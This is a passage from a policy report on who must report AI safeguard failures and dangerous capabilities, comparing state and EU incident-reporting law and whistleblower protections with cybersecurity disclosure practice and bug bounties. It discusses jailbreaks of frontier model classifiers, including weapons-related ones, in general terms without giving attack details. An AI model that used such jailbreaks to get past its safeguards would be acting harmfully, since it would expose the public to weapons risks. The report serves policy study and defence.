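| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, possibly because a breach can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

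The Code may require a developer to tell the AI Office about a jailbreak even if it has harmed nobody and is therefore not a serious incident. Before releasing a model, signatories give the Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update this report if they have reasonable grounds to believe the justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include near misses and material changes in what the model can do. Signatories give the Office the updated report within five business days of completing it.

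A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably require an update, because it would defeat the safeguards that the developer's case rested on. It is less clear whether Amazon's finding would. The case for releasing Fable 5 still held if Anthropic was right that the bypass affected only its safety margin, but it may not have if the officials who feared a wider failure were right. The EU's rule can cover dangerous capabilities and safeguard failures, but because the developer makes this judgement first, the rule relies on the candour of the company with the most at stake.

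Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, enough to affect whether it reports.

### Employees and other insiders

Neither California nor the EU requires individual employees to report to the government. Both protect some who choose to.

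SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft protected both employees and contractors, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. These provisions don't protect a contractor hired to attack a model before release, even though that contractor may know more about its weaknesses than most of the permanent staff. They also don't protect a sales engineer who happens to find the same weakness while working with a customer.

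Covered employees may report more than their employer is required to. Under the statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency law. They may report even if no one has been hurt. A safety researcher at Anthropic who reasonably believed that a jailbreak created such a danger could have told the state's attorney general or a federal authority, even though Anthropic had no duty to report it.

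The protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with power to investigate. They do not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, so an employee who reports there may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees in any job, but mainly when they report violations of law, and building a model with a dangerous capability is legal in most cases.

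SB 53 also bars contracts, including non-disclosure agreements, that prevent protected disclosures. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except those about themselves. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

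These protections concern the employer's own activities. If Amazon had forbidden one of its researchers to tell the government about Fable 5, the researcher would have had at best a weak claim under SB 53, because the danger would have come from Anthropic's model. The law gives little protection to employees who find a problem in another company's model, and large companies that test each other's products employ many such people.

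Starting in January 2027, Illinois will protect employees who report. New York relies on its general labour law, which since 2022 has also covered former employees and many independent contractors.

The EU protects a wider group. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former employees, board members and shareholders. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run a secure channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The directive protects only people, so an individual shareholder may qualify but a corporate investor such as Amazon does not. It also requires a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one, so an alarming test result qualifies only if the developer has failed in some duty, such as by leaving the result out of its report to the AI Office.

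The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several gaps in American law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but not investors or rival companies. It would protect those covered when they report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A hired tester who believed that a developer was ignoring a dangerous jailbreak would therefore be protected when reporting it to a federal agency or Congress.

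### Customers, hosts, investors, rivals and evaluators

None of the four laws requires an investor, cloud host, rival or hired evaluator to report a danger in another company's model. SB 53 requires each developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, so Amazon had no duty to report on Claude just because it trains models of its own. Its investment in Anthropic didn't create a duty either, because SB 53 uses corporate ties only to calculate a developer's revenue, and counts only companies under common control. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires manufacturers to report flaws in their own software products.

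SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois will provide one too. The reporter gives the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The agency need not ask who the reporter works for or whether they own shares in the developer or a competitor, so it could easily mistake a competitor's report for one from a disinterested researcher.

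The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The public can report only critical safety incidents, the same narrow category that developers must report. If Amazon had used the public form in June, it would have struggled to explain why its finding qualified. The Office or the attorney general can pass a qualifying report to the federal government, but neither has to. The law also does not protect outside reporters if a developer suspends their accounts or sues them for breaking its terms of use.

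Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives one group of outsiders a stronger right. "Downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, can lodge a complaint with the AI Office. They must name the developer's contact point, describe the facts and say which provisions they think the developer has broken. A firm that sells a medical assistant built on Claude could complain that Anthropic had failed to manage the model's risks. A cloud company could also complain if it builds products on the model, but probably not if it only rents out access.

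A complaint under Article 89 must allege a breach of the Act, so the complainant has to accuse its own supplier. A customer that only wants someone to check a worrying result may prefer to stay silent or call the developer. Independent researchers and rivals that do not build on the model have no right to complain under Article 89, though a scientific panel that advises the AI Office can raise alerts.

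Hired evaluators generally report to whoever hired them, and their contracts determine what they may tell anyone else. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have independent auditors, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the state will still get the audit report from the developer, which must supply it to the emergency agency and attorney general on request. California has also passed two laws on outside assessors, according to the Governor's announcement. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

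These laws cover investors mainly through ownership disclosures. New York will require large developers to identify everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, and to renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. If Amazon's stake in Anthropic counts as ownership under that rule, a New York official who received a report from Amazon could find the stake in Anthropic's statement. The statement will not include cloud contracts or supply deals with competitors, which gave Amazon equally important interests in the Fable 5 case.

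### What Congress might change

Federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous capabilities or safeguard failures. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days to examine them before other trusted partners get access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria for covered models are narrow. The order also focuses on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but not with hacking might be missed. A review before release would also have missed a jailbreak that Amazon found after release.

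The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 that would set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, along with security testing of frontier models. Testing before release would give the government more findings, but would not by itself require anyone to report what they discover later. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October.

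For reporting, the most important question about any federal bill is how it would affect state law. The Trump administration wants one national law in place of varying state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, American developers would have to report serious AI incidents to authorities in Europe but not in the United States.

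Some states allow a federal standard to replace their own, which avoids duplicate reporting. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard no longer has to follow California's, and the federal standard need not require any report to the state. Breaking the federal standard would then also violate state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose it. New York has a similar provision. In Illinois, the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessments and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

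### Whether developers should carry the duty

Legislators made developers responsible for reporting because developers know the most about their models. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that only the companies can give governments the information they lack, since the companies hold the test results, the records of use and the details of how they built the model. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technologies in depth. Unlike an investor, a developer can also act on what it reports, by retraining a classifier or withdrawing a model.

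Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report much more than any current American law requires, including near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this information, but commercially sensitive details of how companies train their models would go only to governments. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. This would give them a selfish reason to take part, though a company that thinks it is ahead might prefer to keep its secrets. Several of the proposal's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have had to comply with it.

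One objection to relying on developers to report is that the company with the best information also has the most to lose by reporting, and a California fine of at most $1 million is trivial beside that loss. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent AI break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were attacked and voluntary statements by developers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. This shows that the rules missed important events, but it is weaker evidence that developers hide such events, because California's reporting threshold did not cover the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI disclosed it anyway. However, Hugging Face knew that it had been hacked and could have gone public, so OpenAI's disclosure is little evidence of how a developer would handle a finding that nobody outside the company had seen.

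A duty to report what a company discovers may also discourage it from looking. The state laws partly address this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and by letting the attorney general penalise them if they do not follow their own plans. In Illinois, the auditors provide a further check. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A company would therefore risk a penalty if it publicly dismissed a jailbreak that its own tests showed to be gravely dangerous, even though it had no duty to report the jailbreak.

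*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this combination. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so the state should let companies use their expertise to design safety practices, then verify what the companies claim. It also concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The field is small enough that one of the report's writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI.

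GovAI proposes covering near misses and incidents during training, requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases, and trying out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for early and candid reports. A safe harbour makes honesty less risky, but it could also let a company escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it promptly. Protecting only the contents of the report, and leaving the underlying conduct open to penalty, would reduce that problem.

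Legislators could instead extend the reporting duty to everyone who finds a danger. An agency would hear from people whose interests differ from the developer's, but it would also receive many duplicate and mistaken reports. Rivals would have a legal excuse to report each other constantly. Some outside researchers, who already have less money and legal help than the companies, might stop testing if the law required them to report every ambiguous result.

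The case for a developer's duty is also stronger for safeguard failures than for capabilities. Only the developer can repair a safeguard failure, while the wider group of defenders that O'Brien and colleagues describe may need information about capabilities more than the developer does.

A narrower rule requiring developers to forward credible outside reports of safeguard failures would have helped in June, since Anthropic already had Amazon's report. None of the four laws clearly requires this when the failure has not caused harm. If Anthropic had been required to send the report to a designated agency within a few days, along with its own assessment, officials could have compared the two. Anthropic would still have had a reason to play the finding down, but Amazon could have checked that the report had arrived, and the agency could have called both companies.

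### Duties and permissions by finder

| Finder | Duty to report | Permission or protection | Deadline | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under California law | Critical safety incidents | May also report incidents with models below the size threshold | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
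| Developer under New York law, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | May add to a report later | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; also police or a public safety agency in urgent cases |
| Developer under Illinois law, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | – | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | State emergency agency and attorney general |
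| Developer under EU law | Serious incidents; for Code signatories, also updates when the case for release no longer holds | – | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code; updates within 5 business days of completion | AI Office |
| Employee | None | California protects safety staff; the EU protects anyone who reports a breach learned of through work | None | California attorney general or a federal authority; AI Office |
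| Contracted evaluator | None, unless its contract creates one | EU protection for individuals who report breaches; public channel in California | None | AI Office; Office of Emergency Services |
| Government tester | None under these laws | Depends on its agency's rules | None | Its own agency |
| Cloud host or customer | None | Public channel in California; EU complaint if it builds AI systems on the model | None | Office of Emergency Services; AI Office |
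| Investor | None | Public channel in California; EU protection for individual shareholders who learn of a breach through work | None | Office of Emergency Services; AI Office |
| Rival or independent researcher | None | Public channel in California | None | Office of Emergency Services |

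## How cybersecurity handles vulnerability reports

Outsiders have reported flaws in companies' software for decades, mostly without a law that tells them how. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first report the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes a detailed guide to the practice.

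### One flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a researcher notices that changing a number in the web address of a hospital's booking system brings up another patient's appointments. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides what should follow into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. ("CVD" stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.)

After confirming a flaw, the researcher stops testing and privately sends the vendor the steps to reproduce it. The vendor should acknowledge the report within two or three business days, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in July with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK.

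The vendor's engineers repeat the steps to check that the flaw is real, then decide how urgent it is. They write and test a patch, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. The joint guidance recommends showing the patch to the researcher, who may notice if it doesn't fully work. The vendor then publishes an advisory for hospitals that describes the flaw and how to fix it. The advisory includes a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Patients' records remain at risk from the flaw until the hospitals install the patch.

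Two international standards cover this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor handles reports internally. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023) explains that a 2020 law required the US standards agency, NIST, to align its guidelines for federal systems with both standards as far as practicable.

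CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability from the reporter, who passes the finding on, though they are often the same person. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers found the bypass, but its chief executive described it to officials. A finding can lose detail or gain emphasis when someone else passes it on, and the finder and the reporter may have different interests.

Reporting is normally voluntary. CERT/CC, a disclosure coordinator, writes in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it knows of no requirement for finders to tell the vendor, and that going public immediately can be a valid choice.

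### Coordinators, silent vendors and shared flaws

A researcher who can't reach the vendor, or doesn't trust it, can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC first checks the report and may decline the case, for instance because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets a publication date and helps with the patch. It usually shows the researcher and the vendor a draft of its advisory one or two weeks before publication. The researcher agrees that CERT/CC has the final say over its own advisory, but remains free to publish the finding separately at any time.

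This arrangement helps when the finder has a commercial stake, because a neutral party examines the claim and the vendor can answer it. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator publishes the vendor's statement even when the vendor disagrees with the coordinator's assessment. In June, officials heard Amazon's account and Anthropic's objections in separate phone calls.

CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive once an agreed embargo has expired and the vendor has been silent for at least two weeks. If the two sides never agreed on an embargo, the vendor has six weeks from its last reply. The reporter may then publish, preferably having sent the vendor a copy a few days earlier. If a vendor examines a report and refuses to act, the reporter does not have to wait any longer.

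When a flaw affects several vendors, who writes the fix depends on how they came to share the flaw. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes two patterns. In a "vertical" case, many products contain the same faulty component. One company writes the fix, and the others build it into their products. A fix for an Android phone may have to go from the component's developer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and the network operator before it reaches the owner. In a "horizontal" case, many vendors have made the same mistake separately, so each must write its own fix. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with similar encryption errors and dealt with thousands of vendors.

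CERT/CC says horizontal cases are rare in software. They may be common in AI, because each developer trains its own models and safeguards. If a jailbreak works on models from five companies, each company has to block it separately.

A coordinator also reduces the number of communication channels needed. CERT/CC points out that a group of N participants contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so twelve organisations need 66 channels to all talk to each other directly, but only 12 if they go through a coordinator. Zhu and colleagues thought a responsible researcher might want to notify roughly twelve organisations about a single AI flaw.

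Each extra participant could also leak the flaw, so CERT/CC suggests considering shorter embargoes when many vendors are involved, even though these flaws usually take longer to fix.

### Deadlines

A vendor with no deadline may never fix a flaw. In a policy that took effect on 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) promised to publish reported flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, or later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough target for a large organisation. It also believes that people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

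Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products from any company, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy page last updated in July 2025. The team has changed its rule several times:

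| Year | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if the vendor commits to a date for the patch | Patches due just after the deadline |
| 2020 | Details published on day 90 even if the fix comes sooner | Superficial fixes, and users who had not yet installed them |
| 2021 | Details published 30 days after the fix, if the vendor meets the deadline | Slow patching and slow installation |
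| 2025 | Vendor, product and deadline named about a week after the report | Delays in passing fixes on to companies that build on the product |

The 2020 version rewarded vendors for fixing flaws quickly, since a vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 gave its users 70 days to install the patch before the details came out. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, hoped the policy would also stop vendors from "papering over the cracks" to meet the deadline. Willis (2021) describes a similar grace period of three days for flaws already under attack.

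The 2025 change is more controversial. Willis (2025) calls the early notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it leaves out technical details. But CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease", because skilled people can often find a flaw once they know which feature contains it. Project Zero's notices name only a product or component, such as Apple's "Image Codecs", but even that narrows the search. The risk has probably grown now that attackers can use AI models to search.

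Project Zero's records are some evidence that deadlines speed up fixes. Since the grace period began in February 2015, the team has tracked 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the grace period. The remaining 60 (3%) became public without a patch. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years.

These figures show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much the deadline helped. Project Zero compared its results with its own researchers' earlier experience, not with similar flaws that had no deadline, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. The share fixed within 90 days has also hardly changed since Google (2015) reported that it was 85% among the first 154 fixed flaws. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so they may have achieved part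 of the gain by delaying work on other finders' reports.

### Project Zero and Google's competitors

Google, which runs Project Zero, competes with many of the companies whose flaws the team publishes. In January 2015 the team published details of a Microsoft flaw two days before the patch was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Microsoft thought it was wrong for a company to look for flaws in competitors' products, press them to meet a deadline and then publish before a fix was ready.

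Microsoft also argued that early publication hurts users. It said attackers almost never exploited privately reported flaws before the fix came out, but exploited flaws that were made public first far more often. Project Zero replies that publishing unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers. It says it usually publishes only one part of what an attack requires, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. Both were defending their own practice, and neither published data that would settle the question.

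A month after Microsoft's complaint, Google introduced the 14-day grace period, which would have covered the disputed patch. Google kept the deadline and promised to treat all vendors, including itself, "strictly equally". Schneier (2017), in *Google Discloses Details of an Unpatched Microsoft Vulnerability*, supported deadlines but wondered how much competitive pressure Google's team was under to find embarrassing flaws in rivals' products.

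The same suspicion arose in August 2018, when Epic Games released Fortnite for Android outside Google's app store, where Google takes a share of sales. Google found that a malicious app could hijack the game's installer, and told Epic on 15 August. According to TechTarget's *Fortnite vulnerability on Android causes disclosure tension*, Epic had a patch within a day and asked Google to wait the full 90 days so that users could install it. Google published on 24 August, saying its standard practice allowed this once a patch had been available for seven days. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, suggested that Google had endangered users as part of a publicity campaign against Epic's decision to avoid the store, according to WRAL TechWire's *Epic Games unhappy with Google for disclosing security flaw in Android installer* (2018).

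Google could cite a rule that existed before the dispute, but the rule also suited its commercial interests. The version Project Zero adopted in 2020 would have given Epic its 90 days. Willis explained that vendors had found the old practice unpredictable because Project Zero's researchers decided when a flaw counted as fixed.

Project Zero publishes enough for outsiders to check whether it favours Google. It lists every extension beyond the normal rule, ten in 2,103 cases. The longest gave 216 days to Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of current reports, showed six unfixed flaws past their deadline on 3 November 2026, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. This is good evidence that the team doesn't hide its employer's failures.

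The team also keeps its reports on other companies' software from the rest of Google until publication, except for a few engineers who work with the team part-time, so Google can't protect its own systems before its competitors can. No outside auditor appears to check this, but the rule removes one commercial advantage of finding vulnerabilities.

Giving every company the same deadline doesn't stop a company from choosing whom to investigate. Of the 44 reports still within their deadline on the same list, 33 concerned Apple and three concerned Google. The reason may be innocent, since most of the Apple reports involve image-processing code and researchers often find many similar flaws in one place. But a company could follow Project Zero's rule and still harm a rival by examining the rival's products more often than its own.

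### When governments learn of a flaw

Governments normally learn of a flaw when the public does, after the vendor has had time to fix it. But CERT/CC may give advance warning to its sponsors, and to operators of critical infrastructure that it believes are at risk.

European law requires earlier notice when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to give an early warning of such flaws within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, advised companies in July to check that they could meet these deadlines. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

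China's 2021 rules go further by requiring manufacturers to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited them. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw weeks before a patch exists.

The danger is that a government may use reported flaws to break into other people's systems. Under the EU rule, officials mostly hear of flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, while under the Chinese rule they may hear of flaws that no attacker knows about, which are more valuable to an intelligence service.

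*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how the US government decides whether to tell a vendor about a flaw it has discovered or obtained. An agency submits the flaw and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five business days to object, followed by up to seven for discussion. A board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Defense and the CIA, aims for consensus but can vote. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the vendor should hear within seven business days where possible. The board must reconsider a decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

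The policy favours disclosure unless there is an overriding intelligence, law-enforcement or military need, but outsiders can't easily check how officials apply it. Some categories of flaw are exempt, and the list is classified. Agreements with private companies can also restrict disclosure, so a finder could tell the government about a flaw on condition that it doesn't tell the vendor. The NSA, which uses such flaws to gather intelligence, runs the secretariat. It must be neutral in that role, but it has what the National Academies would call a conflict of obligation.

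A finder can avoid most of this by telling the vendor first. The process covers only flaws that the vendor doesn't know about, so officials can no longer choose to withhold the flaw from the vendor.

AI safeguard failures would probably fall outside the process, because it excludes "misuse of available device features" and a jailbreak typically uses a chatbot's ordinary text box. A US agency that learned of a jailbreak from someone other than the developer would therefore probably have no duty under this policy even to consider telling the developer.

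### AI companies as finders

AI developers now find many flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers its reports to vendors and to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A security engineer checks each finding, and OpenAI then reports it privately. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. Unlike Project Zero, it does not commit to a deadline. It reserves the right to inform CISA, similar bodies abroad or the public without consent, for instance if the vendor is unlikely to act.

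This flexibility lets OpenAI give a small team more time when it needs it, but it also gives OpenAI more room to favour itself. OpenAI may publish to protect its own "rights, privacy, safety, security or property". When OpenAI finds a flaw, its disclosure team checks whether the company uses the affected product and, if so, alerts the relevant staff. Project Zero's restrictions are meant to prevent this kind of head start. OpenAI's policy has no special rule for flaws in the products of competitors or of companies it has invested in.

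Flaws can also be reported faster than maintainers can fix them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 apparent flaws rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse*, and about nine in ten of those checked were real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws published in June across all software, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

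Project Zero set its 90-day deadline when human researchers found most flaws. An AI company can now send one small team hundreds of accurate reports at once, and a fixed deadline for each could force the team to choose which flaws to fix before they become public. A finder that also sells AI tools for repairing code might profit from the backlog. Limiting the number of open reports per vendor would help, but it would not stop attackers who find the same flaws from exploiting them.

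The joint guidance of July 2026 advises companies that receive reports to publish a disclosure policy, accept reports from anyone regardless of nationality, and avoid non-disclosure agreements that prevent finders from ever speaking. It also recommends a safe harbour for good-faith research. It warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently and participants may leak it. The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor that ignores it faces no penalty.

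### Which rules would work for AI

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw. CERT/CC found an exception in machine learning before chatbots became common. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in its updated web edition, describes a warning that attackers could fool every classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. No vendor owned the method, its inventors could not repair systems that other people had built, and no list of those people existed. Amazon's finding was easier to handle because it concerned one product whose developer could retrain the classifier. A technique that works on most models is closer to CERT/CC's case.

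How quickly a fix reaches users depends on who runs the model. Anthropic runs Fable 5's safeguards itself, so a new classifier applies to everyone who uses the service as soon as the company switches it on. Project Zero's extra 30 days for installing a patch would serve little purpose in that case. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't recall the copies already in circulation. There is no patch to wait for, but an embargo can still give other defenders time to prepare.

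A long embargo also suits a dangerous capability less well, because the capability may spread before the embargo ends. *Policy Pulse* cites a July evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to five months earlier. A 90-day embargo would last more than half of that time. If a developer discovers a new hacking ability in a model, the people who defend likely targets need to know well before day 90, even if the public doesn't.

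Publishing a jailbreak also does less to help people protect themselves than publishing a software flaw. A hospital that reads about a flaw in its booking system can install a patch or disconnect the system, but members of the public who read the exact wording of a jailbreak have no such defence. Other developers and researchers do benefit from the details, but a finder can send them these privately.

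This weakens the threat of publication that makes deadlines work. Under CERT/CC's advice, a finder who gets only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI, could eventually publish, but no responsible person would publish a way to get guidance on chemical weapons. The finder could instead announce only the developer's name, the product and the date of the report, as Project Zero now does for software. Or the finder could send the report to a government body when the deadline passes. That keeps the details secret, but it works only if the body will examine the report and does not want to use the jailbreak itself.

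Other parts of the process would apply to AI with little change. Developers can acknowledge reports within three days, reproduce the problem, and let finders test the fix. Finders can announce their deadlines in advance. Every embargo would still be provisional, because someone who hasn't agreed to it may discover the same jailbreak.

A written record of each step would have been especially useful in June. CERT/CC accepts early publication when a vendor denies the problem or acts in bad faith, but advises patience when the vendor is making progress. The two sides disagree about whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak. Dated copies of Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply would have shown officials what Anthropic had promised to do and how much time it had had to do it.

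### The finder's finances

Coordinated disclosure has almost no rules about the finder's financial interests. CERT/CC advises vendors to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well. It reproduces a list of common motives that includes profit, curiosity, prestige, politics and the wish to protect people, but it doesn't ask finders to declare theirs. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* refers to general professional codes, including one under which journalists should act independently, but has no specific rule for a finder who owns part of the vendor or competes with it.

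The joint guidance recommends that reports include a summary of the flaw or a demonstration of it, and ideally an assessment of its impact. It does not call for disclosing the finder's employer or investments, and it suggests accepting anonymous reports. Anonymity protects researchers who fear retaliation, but it also lets the vendor's competitors, and traders who have bet against its shares, hide their conflicts of interest.

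The omission does less damage in software because the vendor can usually test the claim. For example, a vendor can confirm that changing a number in a web address reveals another patient's appointments, no matter who reported it. Anyone with access to the model can check a jailbreak in much the same way. The jailbreak's severity is harder to check, and a finder with a stake can influence how severe it seems by choosing which examples to include and which models to leave out of the comparison, even if every reported result is accurate.

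## Bug bounty contracts and the law that protects finders

Coordinated disclosure relies mostly on custom, but a bug bounty is a contract in which the company decides what finders may test and whom they may tell. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological and other weapons. Their published terms forbid finders from discussing the results and state no exception for governments.

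### What a bounty contract contains

Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other businesses, and set the current terms in May 2026. It permits testing and promises a safe harbour, meaning that it won't take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The rules forbid breaking into other people's accounts, disrupting the service and keeping any data found. A researcher who suspects that one customer can read another's chats should use two accounts of their own to prove it, and stop testing once they have.

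The terms also limit rewards to flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure. They exclude jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first person whose report it can reproduce. A finder who spends a week working out how serious a flaw is may therefore lose the reward to someone who reports it immediately.

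Researchers must not tell any third party that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for confirming. Anyone who submits a report lets Anthropic share it with third parties to get the flaw fixed, so the company can show the report to a government agency before the finder can. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a similar rule on waiting. Both documents let researchers report similar flaws in other companies' services at any time.

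A weakness of Anthropic's safe harbour is that the company decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith, so a finder in a dispute with the company depends on that same company for legal protection. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, both sides are to settle such disagreements by looking to common practice in security research, which is fairer to finders. Both exclude extortion. Under Anthropic's terms, a finder who demands money before disclosing a flaw loses the protection.

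### American hacking law

A tester in the United States who works without permission may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether ignoring a website's terms of use was enough to violate the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database in exchange for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his login gave him access. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the Act covers only people who enter areas of a computer that are closed to them. It compared the test to whether a gate is up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether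 only technical barriers count as gates or whether rules in contracts and policies do too.

Like Van Buren, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has a valid account and breaks the rules only in how they use it. The text box they type into is open to every customer. But a developer could argue that its classifier is a gate and that the jailbreak bypassed it. That argument would be stronger against a researcher who opened a new account after the developer banned the old one. Researchers who test safeguards often have to decide whether to do this, because their requests look like an attacker's and can get them banned.

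In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers people who test a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and who use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition in its safe harbour.

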